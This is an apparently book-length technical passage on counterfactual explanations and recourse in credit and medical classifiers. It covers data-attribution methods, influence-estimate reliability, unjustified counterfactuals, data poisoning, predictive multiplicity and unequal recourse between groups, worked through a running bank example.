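The algorithm also measures only the indirect influence that data has on an explanation through the model. In the bank example, the nearest-neighbour advice depended on the record at 50 even while the model stayed fixed. The algorithm would not measure that record's influence as a neighbour, because the gradient steps change the model but not the pool of possible neighbours.

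### Replacing the cost with a score gap

Recomputing the explanation after every update takes a lot of computation. With German Credit's 1,000 applicants split five ways, each model trains on 800 and is tested on the other 200. If the model rejects 60 of those 200, recomputing the average cost of their counterfactuals after each of the 800 updates in a single pass takes 800 × 60 = 48,000 counterfactual searches.

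Artelt and Hammer avoid this by using the gap between the network's two output scores in place of the cost:

cost of recourse at x ≈ |g₀(x) − g₁(x)|

Here g₀ is the score for rejection and g₁ the score for approval. The network picks the class with the higher score, so the gap between the scores is zero at the decision boundary. Computing the gap takes one run of the network per person and no search.

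The shortcut comes from Sharma, Gee and colleagues (2020), in *FaiR-N*, who trained networks to keep rejected people in different groups at similar distances from the boundary. They began with a more careful estimate of the distance:

distance ≈ |f₀(x) − f₁(x)| / ‖∇f₀(x) − ∇f₁(x)‖

In this formula, f₀ and f₁ are the scores converted to probabilities, and the denominator is how fast the gap between them changes as the person's data changes. Training with this formula requires second derivatives, which are slow to compute, so Sharma and colleagues dropped the denominator and used the raw scores.

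A linear model shows the problem with that. Suppose the bank's network approves anyone whose approval score minus rejection score, 0.1 × (income − 45), is above zero. For an applicant with an income of 38, the gap between the two scores is 0.7. Doubling every weight doubles the gap to 1.4, but the threshold is still 45, so the applicant still needs 7 more, and every other counterfactual also stays the same. Sharma and colleagues offer a proof that the gap is close to the true distance near the boundary, but the proof relies on the slope of the gap being about 1. They infer this slope from how fast the probabilities respond to the scores, which does not determine how fast the scores respond to a person's income.

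Training constantly changes the scale of a network's weights, so the shortcut can even get the direction of an effect wrong. For example, if x is income in tens of thousands above or below 45 thousand, the applicant is at x = −0.7. The score is wx + b, with w = 1 and b = 0. A gradient step on an approved record with an income of 70 thousand, or x = 2.5, raises w by 2.5 times as much as b. If b rises to 0.1, w rises to 1.25.

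| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Income threshold (thousands) | 45 | 44.2 |
| Gain the applicant needs (thousands) | 7 | 6.2 |
| Score gap | 0.70 | 0.775 |

The approved record made approval easier, as one would expect, but the algorithm would credit it with raising the cost of recourse.

Sharma and colleagues checked the shortcut against real counterfactuals. In an ordinary network trained on census data, the difference between men's and women's average distance to their counterfactuals was 0.68. It fell to 0.06 when they trained with the shortcut and to 0.03 when they trained with the full formula. This is good evidence that the shortcut works as a training target, but the experiment doesn't test whether the gap tracks small changes in cost from one update to the next, which the algorithm relies on.

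Other work has the same limitation because it also compares cases under one fixed model. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) compares the score gap with the estimated distance to the boundary in image classifiers trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to their inputs. The correlation was up to 0.86 in most of the models but much weaker in two. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* also treats a raw score near zero as a sign that a case is close to the boundary. The algorithm, however, has to compare the same people under hundreds of successive models, and changes in the scale of the weights distort that comparison.

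That 2026 paper describes a search for altered training sets that would change a single prediction. These should be easiest to find for cases near the model's decision boundary.

For some explanation methods, even the exact distance to the boundary would not be enough. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) reports that the distance to a counterfactual depends on both how near the boundary is and how much data lies close to the target region. Nearest unlike neighbours and prototypes depend heavily on where the data lies, which the score gap does not directly measure.

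### Does removing the influential examples make recourse cheaper?

Artelt and Hammer tested the algorithm on two small datasets, using a small neural network as the model. The Diabetes data describes 442 patients by their sex and nine numeric attributes, and the model predicts whether a measure of their disease a year later will be high or low. German Credit has 20 attributes, but the study used only the seven numeric ones.

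They split each dataset into five folds and tested on each fold in turn after training on the other four. In each round they scored the training examples by their effect on the average cost of recourse, removed between 1% and 30% of them, starting with those that raised the cost most, and retrained the network. They then measured the average cost for the people in the test set whom the new network rejected, using real counterfactuals so that the result does not depend on the score gap. They used three explanation methods (nearest unlike neighbours, prototype-guided search and Wachter's method) and averaged over five training runs to reduce the effect of randomness in training.

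For comparison, the researchers removed either the same number of examples at random or those that ordinary Data Shapley rated most important for accuracy. They also tracked the network's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

| Examples removed | Average cost of recourse | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest credit for raising the cost | Fell significantly in almost all cases | Fell |
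| Most important for accuracy (Data Shapley) | Often rose | Fell further |
| Random | Often rose | Changed little |

The effects grew as more examples were removed. Artelt and Hammer present the results as curves and give no figures for the average cost of recourse, so it is hard to say how much easier recourse would become for an applicant. But the contrast with random removal shows that the reduction in cost did not come merely from training on less data. The contrast with Data Shapley suggests that the examples that raise the cost of recourse are largely different from those that make the model accurate.

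The F1 comparison is less impressive than it looks because the Data Shapley baseline removes the most useful examples first, which is bound to damage the model. Random removal is a fairer baseline, and compared with it, making recourse easier reduced accuracy somewhat.

A lower average may also be misleading, because removing examples changes who gets rejected. Suppose three applicants earn 25, 38 and 47 thousand. With a threshold of 45, the model rejects the first two, who need 20 and 7 more, an average of 13.5. If the threshold rises to 48, it rejects all three, and they need 23, 10 and 1 more. The average falls to 11.3 even though every applicant is worse off. The definition Sharma and colleagues use avoids this by counting approved people as needing no increase, so the average over all three applicants rises from 9 to 11.3.

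Artelt and Hammer average only over people the model rejects, and the change in F1 means that some decisions must have changed, so the average may cover different people. This could raise or lower it. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (Naggita and LaChance, 2025) makes such an effect plausible. It studied accuracy-based scores on nine datasets, including German Credit, and found that removing the lowest-scoring 20% of examples worsened the balance between classes in most of them. A model trained on a different mix of approvals and rejections will often reject a different number of people.

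Artelt and Hammer also used the same test set to score the training examples, by their effect on rejected people, and to measure the benefit of removing examples. This is reasonable for explaining why those particular people needed such large changes to reverse their rejection. But the measured benefit is probably too optimistic as a forecast for new applicants, because some examples will have scored highly through quirks of the people in that fold. Each fold has only about 88 patients or 200 applicants, and only the rejected ones count. Scoring the examples on one group and measuring the benefit on another would have shown whether the benefit extends to new people.

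Finally, the algorithm scores examples one at a time, while the experiment removes up to 240 of German Credit's 800 training examples at once. Averaging over random orders divides credit among overlapping examples, but the sum of their credits does not predict the effect of removing them together. Artelt and Hammer acknowledge having no formal guarantee for removing several examples or for the score gap, and they leave the search for influential groups to future work.

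### Removing, reweighting or relabelling an example

So far, influence has meant the effect of removing an example. But a bank that finds the mislabelled record at 110 might prefer to correct its label, and many estimation methods instead calculate what would happen if the record counted for slightly more. These changes have different effects on the applicant who earns 38:

| Change to the record at 110 | Threshold | Gain needed |
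|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 17 |
| Remove it | 45 | 7 |
| Relabel it "approved" | 51.25 | 13.25 |
| Count it twice | 61 | 23 |

Relabelling the record helps the applicant much less than removing it, because the relabelled record raises the average approved income. For other records, the two changes can have opposite effects. Removing the rejected record at 40 raises the threshold from 55 to 56.7, while relabelling it as approved lowers the threshold to 54.2. Whether that record makes recourse harder or easier therefore depends on which change is used to measure its effect.

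Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence score has a definite meaning only once three things have been chosen: the quantity to measure, the change to make to the training example, and how the model trains after that change. They tested how much each choice matters with a logistic regression that classified pictures of clothing, a model simple enough for accurate reference calculations. For each of 1,000 test images, they ranked 1,000 training examples by influence, changed one choice, and ranked them again. They repeated the test with a small neural network and a different set of images.

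The table gives the agreement between the two rankings as Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Loss and raw score of a class | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Change to the example | Removal and a small extra weight | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Change to the example | Removal and a larger extra weight | 0.77 | 0.06 |
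| Training | One gradient step and five steps | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Training | One gradient step and full refitting | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The last row is relevant to Artelt and Hammer's method because they define an example's influence as the effect of retraining without it, but their algorithm adds up the effects of single gradient steps. The figure of 0.04 does not apply directly to their method, since Li and colleagues took one step from a fully trained model, whereas Artelt and Hammer use steps from throughout training. Artelt and Hammer's removal experiment is also some evidence that the two measures are related, at least for large batches of examples. But it provides little evidence about whether removing the top-ranked example would have the largest effect.

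The first row shows why the score gap, a convenient substitute for the distance, should be used with caution. Li and colleagues prove that a substitute leaves the exact ranking for a single case unchanged if it always rises and falls with the original quantity. The score gap does not always do so, since doubling a linear model's weights changes the gap but not the distance.

The choice of quantity also matters in practice. Li and colleagues trained a network on 45,000 images, a fifth of them mislabelled, and used several methods to look for the bad labels. One method, TracIn, adds up the effects of gradient steps at several points during training, which makes it fairly similar to Artelt and Hammer's algorithm. Removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked as most harmful and retraining improved accuracy by 1.1 percentage points when it measured influence on the loss, and by 3.2 points when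 it measured influence on the score of the correct class. Switching from the loss to the class score made another method, LiSSA, worse at detecting bad labels. No quantity seems to work best for every method.

### How reliable are the estimates?

Even after all three choices, the estimate may be inaccurate. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, tested a standard method that predicts the effect of removing an example by calculating the effect of giving it a tiny extra weight and scaling the result. They trained models on 100 random halves of the data and checked whether the method predicted which halves would produce higher or lower outputs for a given test image. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs ranged from 0.43 for photographs of food to 0.50 for handwritten digits. The estimates are therefore informative, but a lender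 could not safely use one on its own to tell an applicant that a particular record had raised their cost.

Routine decisions about preparing the data can also change the scores. Naggita and LaChance deleted some values from their datasets, handled the gaps in 12 common ways, and recomputed the scores each time. On a dataset about contraceptive choices with 30% of values missing, dropping the incomplete columns and estimating the missing values from the other columns produced Data Shapley rankings with a τ of only 0.32. These scores were for accuracy, and nobody appears to have run the same test for explanations. There is little reason to expect explanations to be more stable, since they depend on the same trained models and also require a search.

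Rough scores can still be useful for deciding which records to check first. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the images in the original digits dataset by how much each one influenced the model's error on that same image, then inspected the top 20 by eye. They judged 16 of them to be mislabelled or ambiguous. A bank could similarly score its records for their influence on a strange explanation and ask a clerk to check the top 20 against the original files.

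The bank can then apply Artelt and Hammer's definition directly to each record that looks suspicious, by retraining without the record, or with its label corrected, and recomputing the applicant's explanation. This takes a few training runs per record, to average out the randomness of training, and avoids both the score gap and the single gradient steps. It would also be useful to know which part of a record is responsible. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) links an image classifier's prediction to regions of particular training images, and the method exposed cases where a model had learned to rely on an irrelevant patch. A version for loan records might show the clerk that the income field or the label is responsible.

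## Why do some counterfactual explanations come out strange?

Tracing a strange explanation back to its training examples works best when a particular record caused it. Some strange explanations instead come from a region where the training set has no records, or from the random numbers used to initialize training. The right remedy depends on the cause, which is rarely clear from the explanation alone.

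Two quick checks can rule out the explanation method as the cause. Running the recommended profile through the model shows whether it gets the desired result. Repeating the search from other starting points, or with another distance measure, shows whether a more sensible change was available. In Wachter's law-school experiment, changing the distance measure was enough to remove the grade-point average of 8.4. If the advice is still strange after both checks, the model itself behaves oddly at that point.

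### Gaps in the data

The bank's six original records include nobody with an income between 20 and 30 thousand. A flexible model could classify all six correctly and approve everyone who earns above 45 thousand or between 24 and 26 thousand. An applicant who earns 29 thousand would then be told that the smallest change that would get them the loan is to earn 3 thousand less.

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path, along which the model's decision never changes, connects it to a training example that the model correctly puts in the same class. The counterfactual at 26 is unjustified because every path from there to the approved record at 50 passes through incomes that the model rejects. With more features, a path can bend around regions that the model rejects, so pockets are harder to spot.

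No computer can check every point on a path. Laugel and colleagues replace it with a chain of points, all in the same predicted class and each less than a small distance ε from the next. Their test for one person works like this:

1. Find the nearest training example that the model correctly puts in the other class, and draw a ball around the person that just reaches it.
2. Scatter random points evenly through the ball and keep those that the model puts in the other class.
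3. Group the points into clusters by linking any two that are closer than ε. The cluster that contains the training example is justified.
4. Extend the search outwards, one training example at a time, to see whether the remaining clusters join up with a correctly classified example further away. Those that never do are unjustified.

They then ran three explanation methods on risky cases, where more than a quarter of the other-class points in the ball were unjustified.

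| Dataset and model | Cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average unjustified share nearby | Justified share of generated counterfactuals, risky cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 0.05% as printed | 63–70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 7% | 67–83% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 16% | 84–100% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 29% | 6% | 93–100% |
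| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 27% | 94–98% |

The Iris average of 0.05% is probably an error for 5%, since an average that low would be inconsistent with the risky Iris cases in the last column.

Between 29% and 81% of cases had a pocket nearby, but the methods produced counterfactuals inside one much less often. The lowest share of justified counterfactuals, 63%, comes from Iris, a small textbook dataset. On the recidivism data, which has the most serious real use of the four, at least 94% were justified even in risky cases. Growing Spheres, a method that looks for the closest point in the other class, did worst or tied for worst in every row. The other two methods favour confident predictions or few changed features, and Laugel and colleagues suggest that they do better because their counterfactuals end up further from the person.

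Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals. It scores people by a weighted sum of their features, so the approved region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A straight line between two approved points never leaves that region, so any counterfactual is connected to any approved training example that the model classifies correctly. A model that copies the label of the nearest training example has none either, because a straight line from any point to its nearest example stays closest to that example. The same reasoning applies to a single decision tree, since each of its final boxes contains a training example with the label that the box predicts. But a random forest takes a vote among many trees, and their overlapping boxes can produce a majority for approval in a spot where no example lies.

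A counterfactual that lies outside any pocket can still give advice that makes no sense. A logistic regression may approve an applicant with negative debt, even though an unbroken path connects that applicant to real customers. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, therefore propose a second measure, proximity. It divides the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified example of its class by the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbour in the class. For one Iris case, Growing Spheres gave a counterfactual with a score of 0.82, which means it was about as close to the data as the data points are to each other. Another method's counterfactual for the same case scored 12.98.

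A failed path test or a high proximity score is good evidence of a gap, but confirming it requires new data. If the bank obtains a few real records with incomes around 25 and retrains the model, the pocket should disappear.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Finding one is much like finding a counterfactual, since both involve searching for a small change that flips the model's decision. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) summarises two attempts to relate them. Freiesleben (2022) treats adversarial examples as counterfactuals that the model misclassifies, and Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022) show that the two coincide under certain conditions.

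Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations by whether the model's new decision is correct. If an applicant earns more and really becomes likelier to repay, the approval is correct. If they close an unused credit card and their chance of repaying stays the same, the model may have approved someone it should have refused. This distinction is hard to apply to recourse because nobody can observe whether a hypothetical applicant would repay. Altmeyer and colleagues instead use the size of the change, treating a counterfactual as adversarial if no single feature changes by more than a set amount.

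Unjustified counterfactuals and adversarial examples overlap less than one might expect. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments in which adversarial examples appeared to satisfy their definition of justified. A tiny, meaningless change can move a rejected customer across the decision boundary into a region with many real approved customers. Such a counterfactual would pass the path test, so passing doesn't show that the advice is meaningful.

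### Imbalanced and mislabelled data

Suppose incomes in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 thousand, centred on 30 for people who should be rejected and 60 for people who should be approved. The threshold that makes the fewest errors is

45 + (10/3) · ln(number rejected / number approved)

With equal numbers of approved and rejected records, the threshold is 45 thousand, so the applicant on 38 thousand needs 7 thousand more. With nine rejected records for each approved one, the threshold rises to 52.3 thousand and the same applicant needs 14.3 thousand more. With nine approved records for each rejected one, it drops to 37.7 thousand and the applicant already qualifies. These shifts are not errors if the training data has the same mix as the people who apply, but they become distortions if, say, the bank kept better files on its bad loans than on its good ones.

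*A Study on Counterfactual Explanations* (Zagorac, 2024), a master's thesis at TU Delft, compared original and imbalanced versions of three datasets and found that imbalance had no consistent effect on the quality of counterfactuals. In some cases, though, the effect was large. On German Credit, the success rate of one version of Wachter's method fell from 99% to 27%. All the tests generated counterfactuals from the smaller class towards the larger one, which has plenty of examples to aim for. Zagorac leaves the opposite direction, which applies when a lender rejects most applicants, to future work.

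Rebalancing the data had a clearer effect. One technique, SMOTE, creates artificial records between existing records of the smaller class. On Give Me Some Credit, a large credit dataset, it reduced the average distance between Wachter-style counterfactuals and real members of the target class from 6.1 to 3.2. But on German Credit, one method for explaining random forests succeeded in only 32% of cases after SMOTE, down from 100%. Zagorac also built a classifier with a bias against one subgroup, and all six versions of the methods tested on it recommended changes that were 9% to 67% larger for that subgroup.

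The effect of wrong labels depends largely on whether the errors all go the same way. If clerks mislabel a random 10% of each of two equal classes, the bank's class averages of 30 and 60 become 33 and 57, and the threshold stays at 45. If they mislabel only a random 10% of the approved records as "rejected", the rejected average rises to 32.7 and the threshold to 46.4. One extreme mislabelled record can do more harm than either pattern of errors, as the income of 110 did.

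A flexible model may instead fit each wrong label separately. A single record wrongly marked "approved" among rejected applicants can create a pocket of approval around itself. A counterfactual in this pocket would pass the path test as justified, because the model's prediction matches the wrong label. Finding label errors therefore requires checking the original files or retraining the model with the suspect labels changed. To check for imbalance, an investigator can compare the mix of outcomes in the training data with the mix among recent applicants, reweight the records to match, and see whether the strange advice goes away.

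### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker who can add records to the training data could make recourse harder on purpose. Suppose the bank's model copies the label of the nearest record. With the six original records, its boundary lies at 45, halfway between the rejected record at 40 and the approved one at 50. If the attacker adds a rejected record at 45, the boundary moves to 47.5, and the applicant on 38 thousand needs 9.5 thousand more instead of 7 thousand.

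Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that such a record always raises the cost of recourse for the targeted person under this kind of model. They also prove that false rejections can raise it for everyone a linear support vector machine rejects. That machine places its boundary in the middle of the widest empty strip between two separable classes, so false rejections inside the strip push the boundary away from all the people it rejects. Their general attack works on the same principle, adding plausible records with the unfavourable label at or just beyond the boundary, close to the people it targets. The target can be one person, the members of one group, or all rejected people. The attacker needs the model's predictions and a way to generate counterfactuals, but no access to the model's internals. Building a model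 that hides unequal recourse requires much more access, including control of the training itself.

They tested the attack on German Credit, the Diabetes data and crime data with 1,994 records, using three kinds of model and four explanation methods. The amount of poison ranged from 5% to 70%.

| Explanation method | Poison used to raise everyone's cost | Median rise in cost | Poison used to widen the gap between groups | Median rise in the gap |
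|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training example | 10% | 0.64 to 9.81 | 10% | 0.13 to 9.06 |
| DiCE | 10% | 0.66 to 9.45 | 40% | 0.08 to 10.09 |
| Prototype-guided search | 20% | 0.38 to 14.22 | 50% | 0.07 to 12.40 |
| FACE | 40% | −0.91 to 15.24 | 40% | −0.20 to 14.32 |

The ranges cover the nine combinations of dataset and model, and cost is again the sum of absolute changes. The results do not include the starting costs, so it is unclear whether a rise of 5 makes recourse slightly harder or twice as hard. The attack on individuals also raised costs, but Artelt and colleagues tried it only with a neural network on the diabetes data.

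Poisoning affected FACE, which searches for a path to approval through well-populated regions, the least. Even at 40% poisoning, the changes it recommended became slightly smaller in three of the nine combinations. Attacks on one group generally needed more poisoned data and had less effect, probably because the groups overlap so much that it is hard to move the boundary for one without moving it for the other.

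If German Credit's training set has 800 records, 10% is about 80 false loan files. An outsider would struggle to get that many into a bank's own records, but an insider or a data vendor might manage it.

Two standard outlier detectors missed more of the poisoned records than random guessing at the true poisoning rate would have. This makes sense, since the records were designed to resemble real ones. The model's accuracy falls as the amount of poison grows, especially in attacks that target everyone, but it can also fall for many other reasons.

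A more promising check is to train a model on an older, trusted copy of the data and look for newer records that contradict it. Poisoned records should appear as a cluster of unfavourable labels on the favourable side of the old model's decision boundary. A real change in the economy or careless data entry could produce the same cluster. Telling an attack from an honest error requires checking who submitted the records and whether the people in them exist.

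### Chance in training

Any threshold between 40 and 50 thousand classifies all six original records correctly, so a threshold of 41 thousand is as accurate as one of 49 thousand. The applicant on 38 thousand needs 3 thousand more under the first and 11 thousand more under the second. The threshold the bank gets may depend on the network's random starting weights or on which records the bank set aside for testing.

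Models with nearly the same accuracy can give different answers about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) connects this with what Black, Raghavan and Solon (2022) call a "crisis of justifiability". Someone earning 45 thousand has good reason to question a model's refusal if an equally accurate model would approve them.

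Recourse can fail for the same reason. An applicant who raises their income to 41 thousand based on the first model's counterfactual will be refused if the bank switches to the second model. Matching the nearest approved record, at 50 thousand, would get them approved under every threshold in the range, but they would have to raise their income by 12 thousand instead of 3 thousand.

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested this trade-off on two credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC. They generated advice for one model and checked whether it also worked on others of similar accuracy. Two of the three methods looked for the smallest change, while the third, C-CHVAE, kept its suggestions close to the data. C-CHVAE's advice held up best on almost all the other models, except on HELOC when the advice came from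 a random forest and the new model was linear. When the advice for HELOC came from the linear model and the new model was a random forest, the plotted success rates for all three methods appear to lie between roughly 4% and 14%. Staying near the data therefore helps, but it doesn't make advice reliable on a very different kind of model.

As in its earlier tests, C-CHVAE's advice required larger percentile shifts, and the records of late payments show why. Most people the model correctly approved paid on time, and C-CHVAE's suggestions followed that pattern. One of the other methods often left late payments unchanged and recommended changes that required smaller percentile shifts. Those changes were enough to get applicants approved by the original model, but left them unlike the customers most models approve.

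In theory, the extra distance has a limit. Suppose the search has a perfect model of the data and replaces each candidate with the nearest realistic profile. The person's own profile is realistic, so the replacement is no further from the candidate than that profile is. The total move is therefore at most twice the distance from the person's profile to the candidate. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove a bound of this form, but expect the distance to be greater with real generative models.

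Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured how often a single change can satisfy several models at once. The experiment used 24 linear models of the German Credit data and limited each person's change to a straight-line distance of 2, with the features on a common scale. On average, 92.5% of people had a successful recourse within that limit for a given model. For 64.4%, every model had one, though not necessarily the same one. Only 57.2% could make a single change that satisfied all 24. With larger changes allowed, up to a distance of 5, Jabbari's method found one that satisfied all 24 for 99.7% of people.

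To find out whether chance is responsible for a strange explanation, the bank can retrain the model several times with different random seeds. If accuracy stays the same but the advice changes, the original advice was partly due to chance. If the advice stays the same every time, that suggests the cause is in the records. Gaps and chance are harder to separate, because a gap in the records often leaves several thresholds possible, and chance then determines which one the model uses. One more record between 40 and 50 would rule out some of those thresholds.

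### What the remedies achieve

Keeping advice close to real records helps with several causes at once. Such advice avoids many of the pockets and holds up better when the model changes, and it made poisoning harder in experiments by Artelt and colleagues. Laugel and colleagues conclude that using training examples remains necessary for now. Apart from the higher cost, the drawback is that such methods need the entire training set, which compromises privacy and security (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023, *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*).

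Another option is to search for advice that works under many models. Jabbari's algorithm first gives all the competing models equal weight and finds the profile within the person's limit that has the best weighted average score. It then gives more weight to the models that score this profile badly, and repeats. The models can be of different kinds, such as a logistic regression and neural networks.

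Advice is less likely to work on models that weren't used in the search. With a limit of 2 on German Credit, 57% of people received advice that all 24 linear models accepted, but only 35.5% received advice that 50 new linear models all accepted. With a limit of 5, the figures were 100% and 99%. A rival method looked for the smallest change that 12 neural networks would all accept, but all 50 new networks accepted its advice in at most 2% of cases. Such advice usually stops at one model's boundary, like the recourse that a few deletions could undo.

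Both approaches leave the bank's model as it is. Counterfactual training, which Altmeyer and colleagues published in January 2026, changes the model. During training, the algorithm repeatedly takes some of the training examples, searches for a counterfactual x′ for each one, and picks a real member x⁺ of the target class. It then adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

score(x′) − score(x⁺)

Here the score is the model's raw output for the target class. Reducing the penalty lowers the score at the counterfactual and raises it at a real record, so later searches have to move towards real data to succeed. The algorithm also saves unfinished counterfactuals from early in each search and trains the model not to change its decision on them, which protects it against adversarial examples. For a feature that people can't change, such as age, the penalty ignores differences between x′ and x⁺.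 This should make the model rely more on the other features.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared the result with the same kind of network after ordinary training. They report that counterfactuals became up to 90% less implausible, but that figure comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles. The results for the four real tables of data are more modest:

| Dataset | Reduction in distance to real members of the target class | Reduction in cost when age is fixed | Successful searches, ordinary training | Successful searches, counterfactual training |
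|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.2% (not significant) | 4% (not significant) | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | 10.7% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10.1% | −18% (a rise) | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 66% | 100% | 94% |

A second measure, which compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole target class, improved by 25% to 63% on these datasets. The models also became much more resistant to adversarial attacks. Accuracy on ordinary data hardly changed, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially.

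The last two columns matter for anyone who wants recourse. On Adult and the credit card data, about three in ten searches found no counterfactual, and the distances are averages over only the searches that succeeded. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would succeed more often and that many of the lost counterfactuals required only small changes but were meaningless. That is plausible, though a rejected applicant may still prefer strange advice that works to no advice. The method also assumes the training data are correct. A record wrongly marked "approved" counts as a real member of its class, so training would pull advice towards it.

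### A faulty explanation or a faulty model?

Laugel and colleagues treat unjustified counterfactuals mainly as a failure of explanation. They argue that a doctor learns nothing useful from an explanation with no connection to any existing medical case, and might be misled by it. The pocket may do little harm to the model's predictions, since few real patients will fall inside it.

Altmeyer and colleagues attribute strange counterfactuals to the model. They point out that a method can produce plausible counterfactuals even when the model is highly vulnerable to implausible ones. If the bank's explanation method skipped the pocket at 25 thousand and recommended an income of 50 thousand, the advice would look sensible, and the bank would never find out that its model approves people for earning less.

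The same dispute arises when two similar people receive very different advice. Laugel and colleagues note that the explanation method may seem unreliable even though the model's decision boundary actually bends between the two people. They add that a method that gave everyone the same advice would be perfectly stable, even if the advice was wrong.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the purpose of the explanation is clear. Pawelczyk and colleagues separate showing how the model behaves near a person from recommending what that person should do. If the purpose is to show the model's behavior, a counterfactual that passes the two checks at the start is accurate even if it looks odd, and hiding it would mislead an auditor. A recommendation has to do more than fit today's model, because the applicant may need months to follow it and the bank may be using a different model by then. The bank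 could therefore send the applicant the advice that stays near real customers, and send the suggestion to earn 3 thousand less to whoever maintains the model.

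## Can unequal recourse between groups be traced to the training data?

One group may get advice that is harder to follow than another's because of the model or the explanation method, or because its rejected members start further from approval. Suppose the bank approves anyone who earns at least 45 thousand, and four men and four women apply.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes of approved applicants | 60, 70 | 60, 70 |
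| Incomes of rejected applicants | 41, 43 | 25, 35 |
| Gains the rejected applicants need | 4, 2 | 20, 10 |
| Average gain needed | 3 | 15 |
| Largest gain needed | 4 | 20 |

On average, the rejected women need a raise five times as large as the rejected men do to be approved. Comparing rejection rates would not reveal this disparity, because the bank rejects half of each group.

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, measure this inequality with the average gap, and Artelt and Hammer use a worst-case gap:

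average gap = |average cost for rejected men − average cost for rejected women|

worst-case gap = |highest cost for a rejected man − highest cost for a rejected woman|

In the example, the average gap is 12 and the worst-case gap is 16.

Such a gap need not come from any single training record. The mislabelled record that moved the bank's threshold from 45 to 55 would add 10 to all four costs here and leave both gaps unchanged. Training data can change the gap by changing who gets rejected or how much each feature counts. Suppose a man and a woman both earn 40 thousand, but he has been in his job for three years and she for one. If the model requires income plus years to reach 45, he needs to earn 2 thousand more and she needs to earn 4 thousand more. If different training data led the model to count each year three times and require 51, he would still need 2 thousand more, but she would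 need 8. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) similarly attributes unequal recourse to how learned boundaries interact with differences between groups.

Both gaps ignore people the model approves. In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) object that this hides how many people need recourse. If rejected men and women both need an average effort of 10 to get approved, but the bank rejects 20% of men and 60% of women, the average effort per applicant is 2 for men and 6 for women. They also propose counting only the effort of qualified people whom the model wrongly rejects, since those people have to make up for the model's mistake. They call this effort, averaged over all qualified people, the social burden.

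### The gap between the sexes in German Credit

Artelt and Hammer measured the worst-case gap between the sexes in each of their five splits of German Credit.

| Explanation method | Worst-case gap, average over splits | Largest in any split | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unlike neighbour | 5.77 | 13.06 | 4.43 |
| Prototype-guided search | 8.31 | 12.01 | 2.20 |
| Wachter's method | 2.07 | 2.97 | 0.53 |

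They call the first two gaps significant and the third not, but don't name a test. They also label the spreads as variances, but five values that average 5.77 and include 13.06 must have a variance of at least 13, so the spreads are probably standard deviations.

To find the training examples responsible, they reused their scoring algorithm, with its score-gap shortcut, to rate each example by its effect on the worst-case gap. They then removed up to 30% of the examples, starting with those that widened the gap most, and retrained the network.

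| Examples removed | Worst-case gap | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest credit for widening the gap | Fell, almost always at least about as much as with Data Shapley | Fell, but much less than with Data Shapley |
| Most important for accuracy (Data Shapley) | Sometimes fell about as much | Often fell drastically |
| Random | No significant fall | Changed least |

Random removal is the fairer comparison, as in the experiment on average cost, and it suggests that the traced examples contributed to the gap. Data Shapley's occasional success may only reflect a change in who gets rejected.

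However, the experiment used only the split with the largest gap. Artelt and Hammer chose it because not every split showed unfairness. That choice is sensible for testing whether the algorithm can find a cause, but it doesn't show whether removing the same records would help in the other four splits or for new applicants.

The worst-case gap is also fragile because it depends on only two people. If the woman who earns 25 thousand in the example had not applied, it would drop from 16 to 6. Chance alone can produce a large gap in small groups. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026), another study of German Credit, used a test set of 200 people, the same size as Artelt and Hammer's, with only 22 rejections in one group and 14 in the other. Suppose the costs in these two groups followed the same exponential distribution, with many small costs, a few large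 ones and an average of 5. The worst-case gap would still average about 7, while the average gap would be only about 1.4. The average cost of 5 is invented, but the calculation shows that a gap of 5.77 or 8.31 need not mean that the model treats the sexes differently. Averaging over several training runs, as Artelt and Hammer did, does not remove this chance variation, because the people in the test set stay the same.

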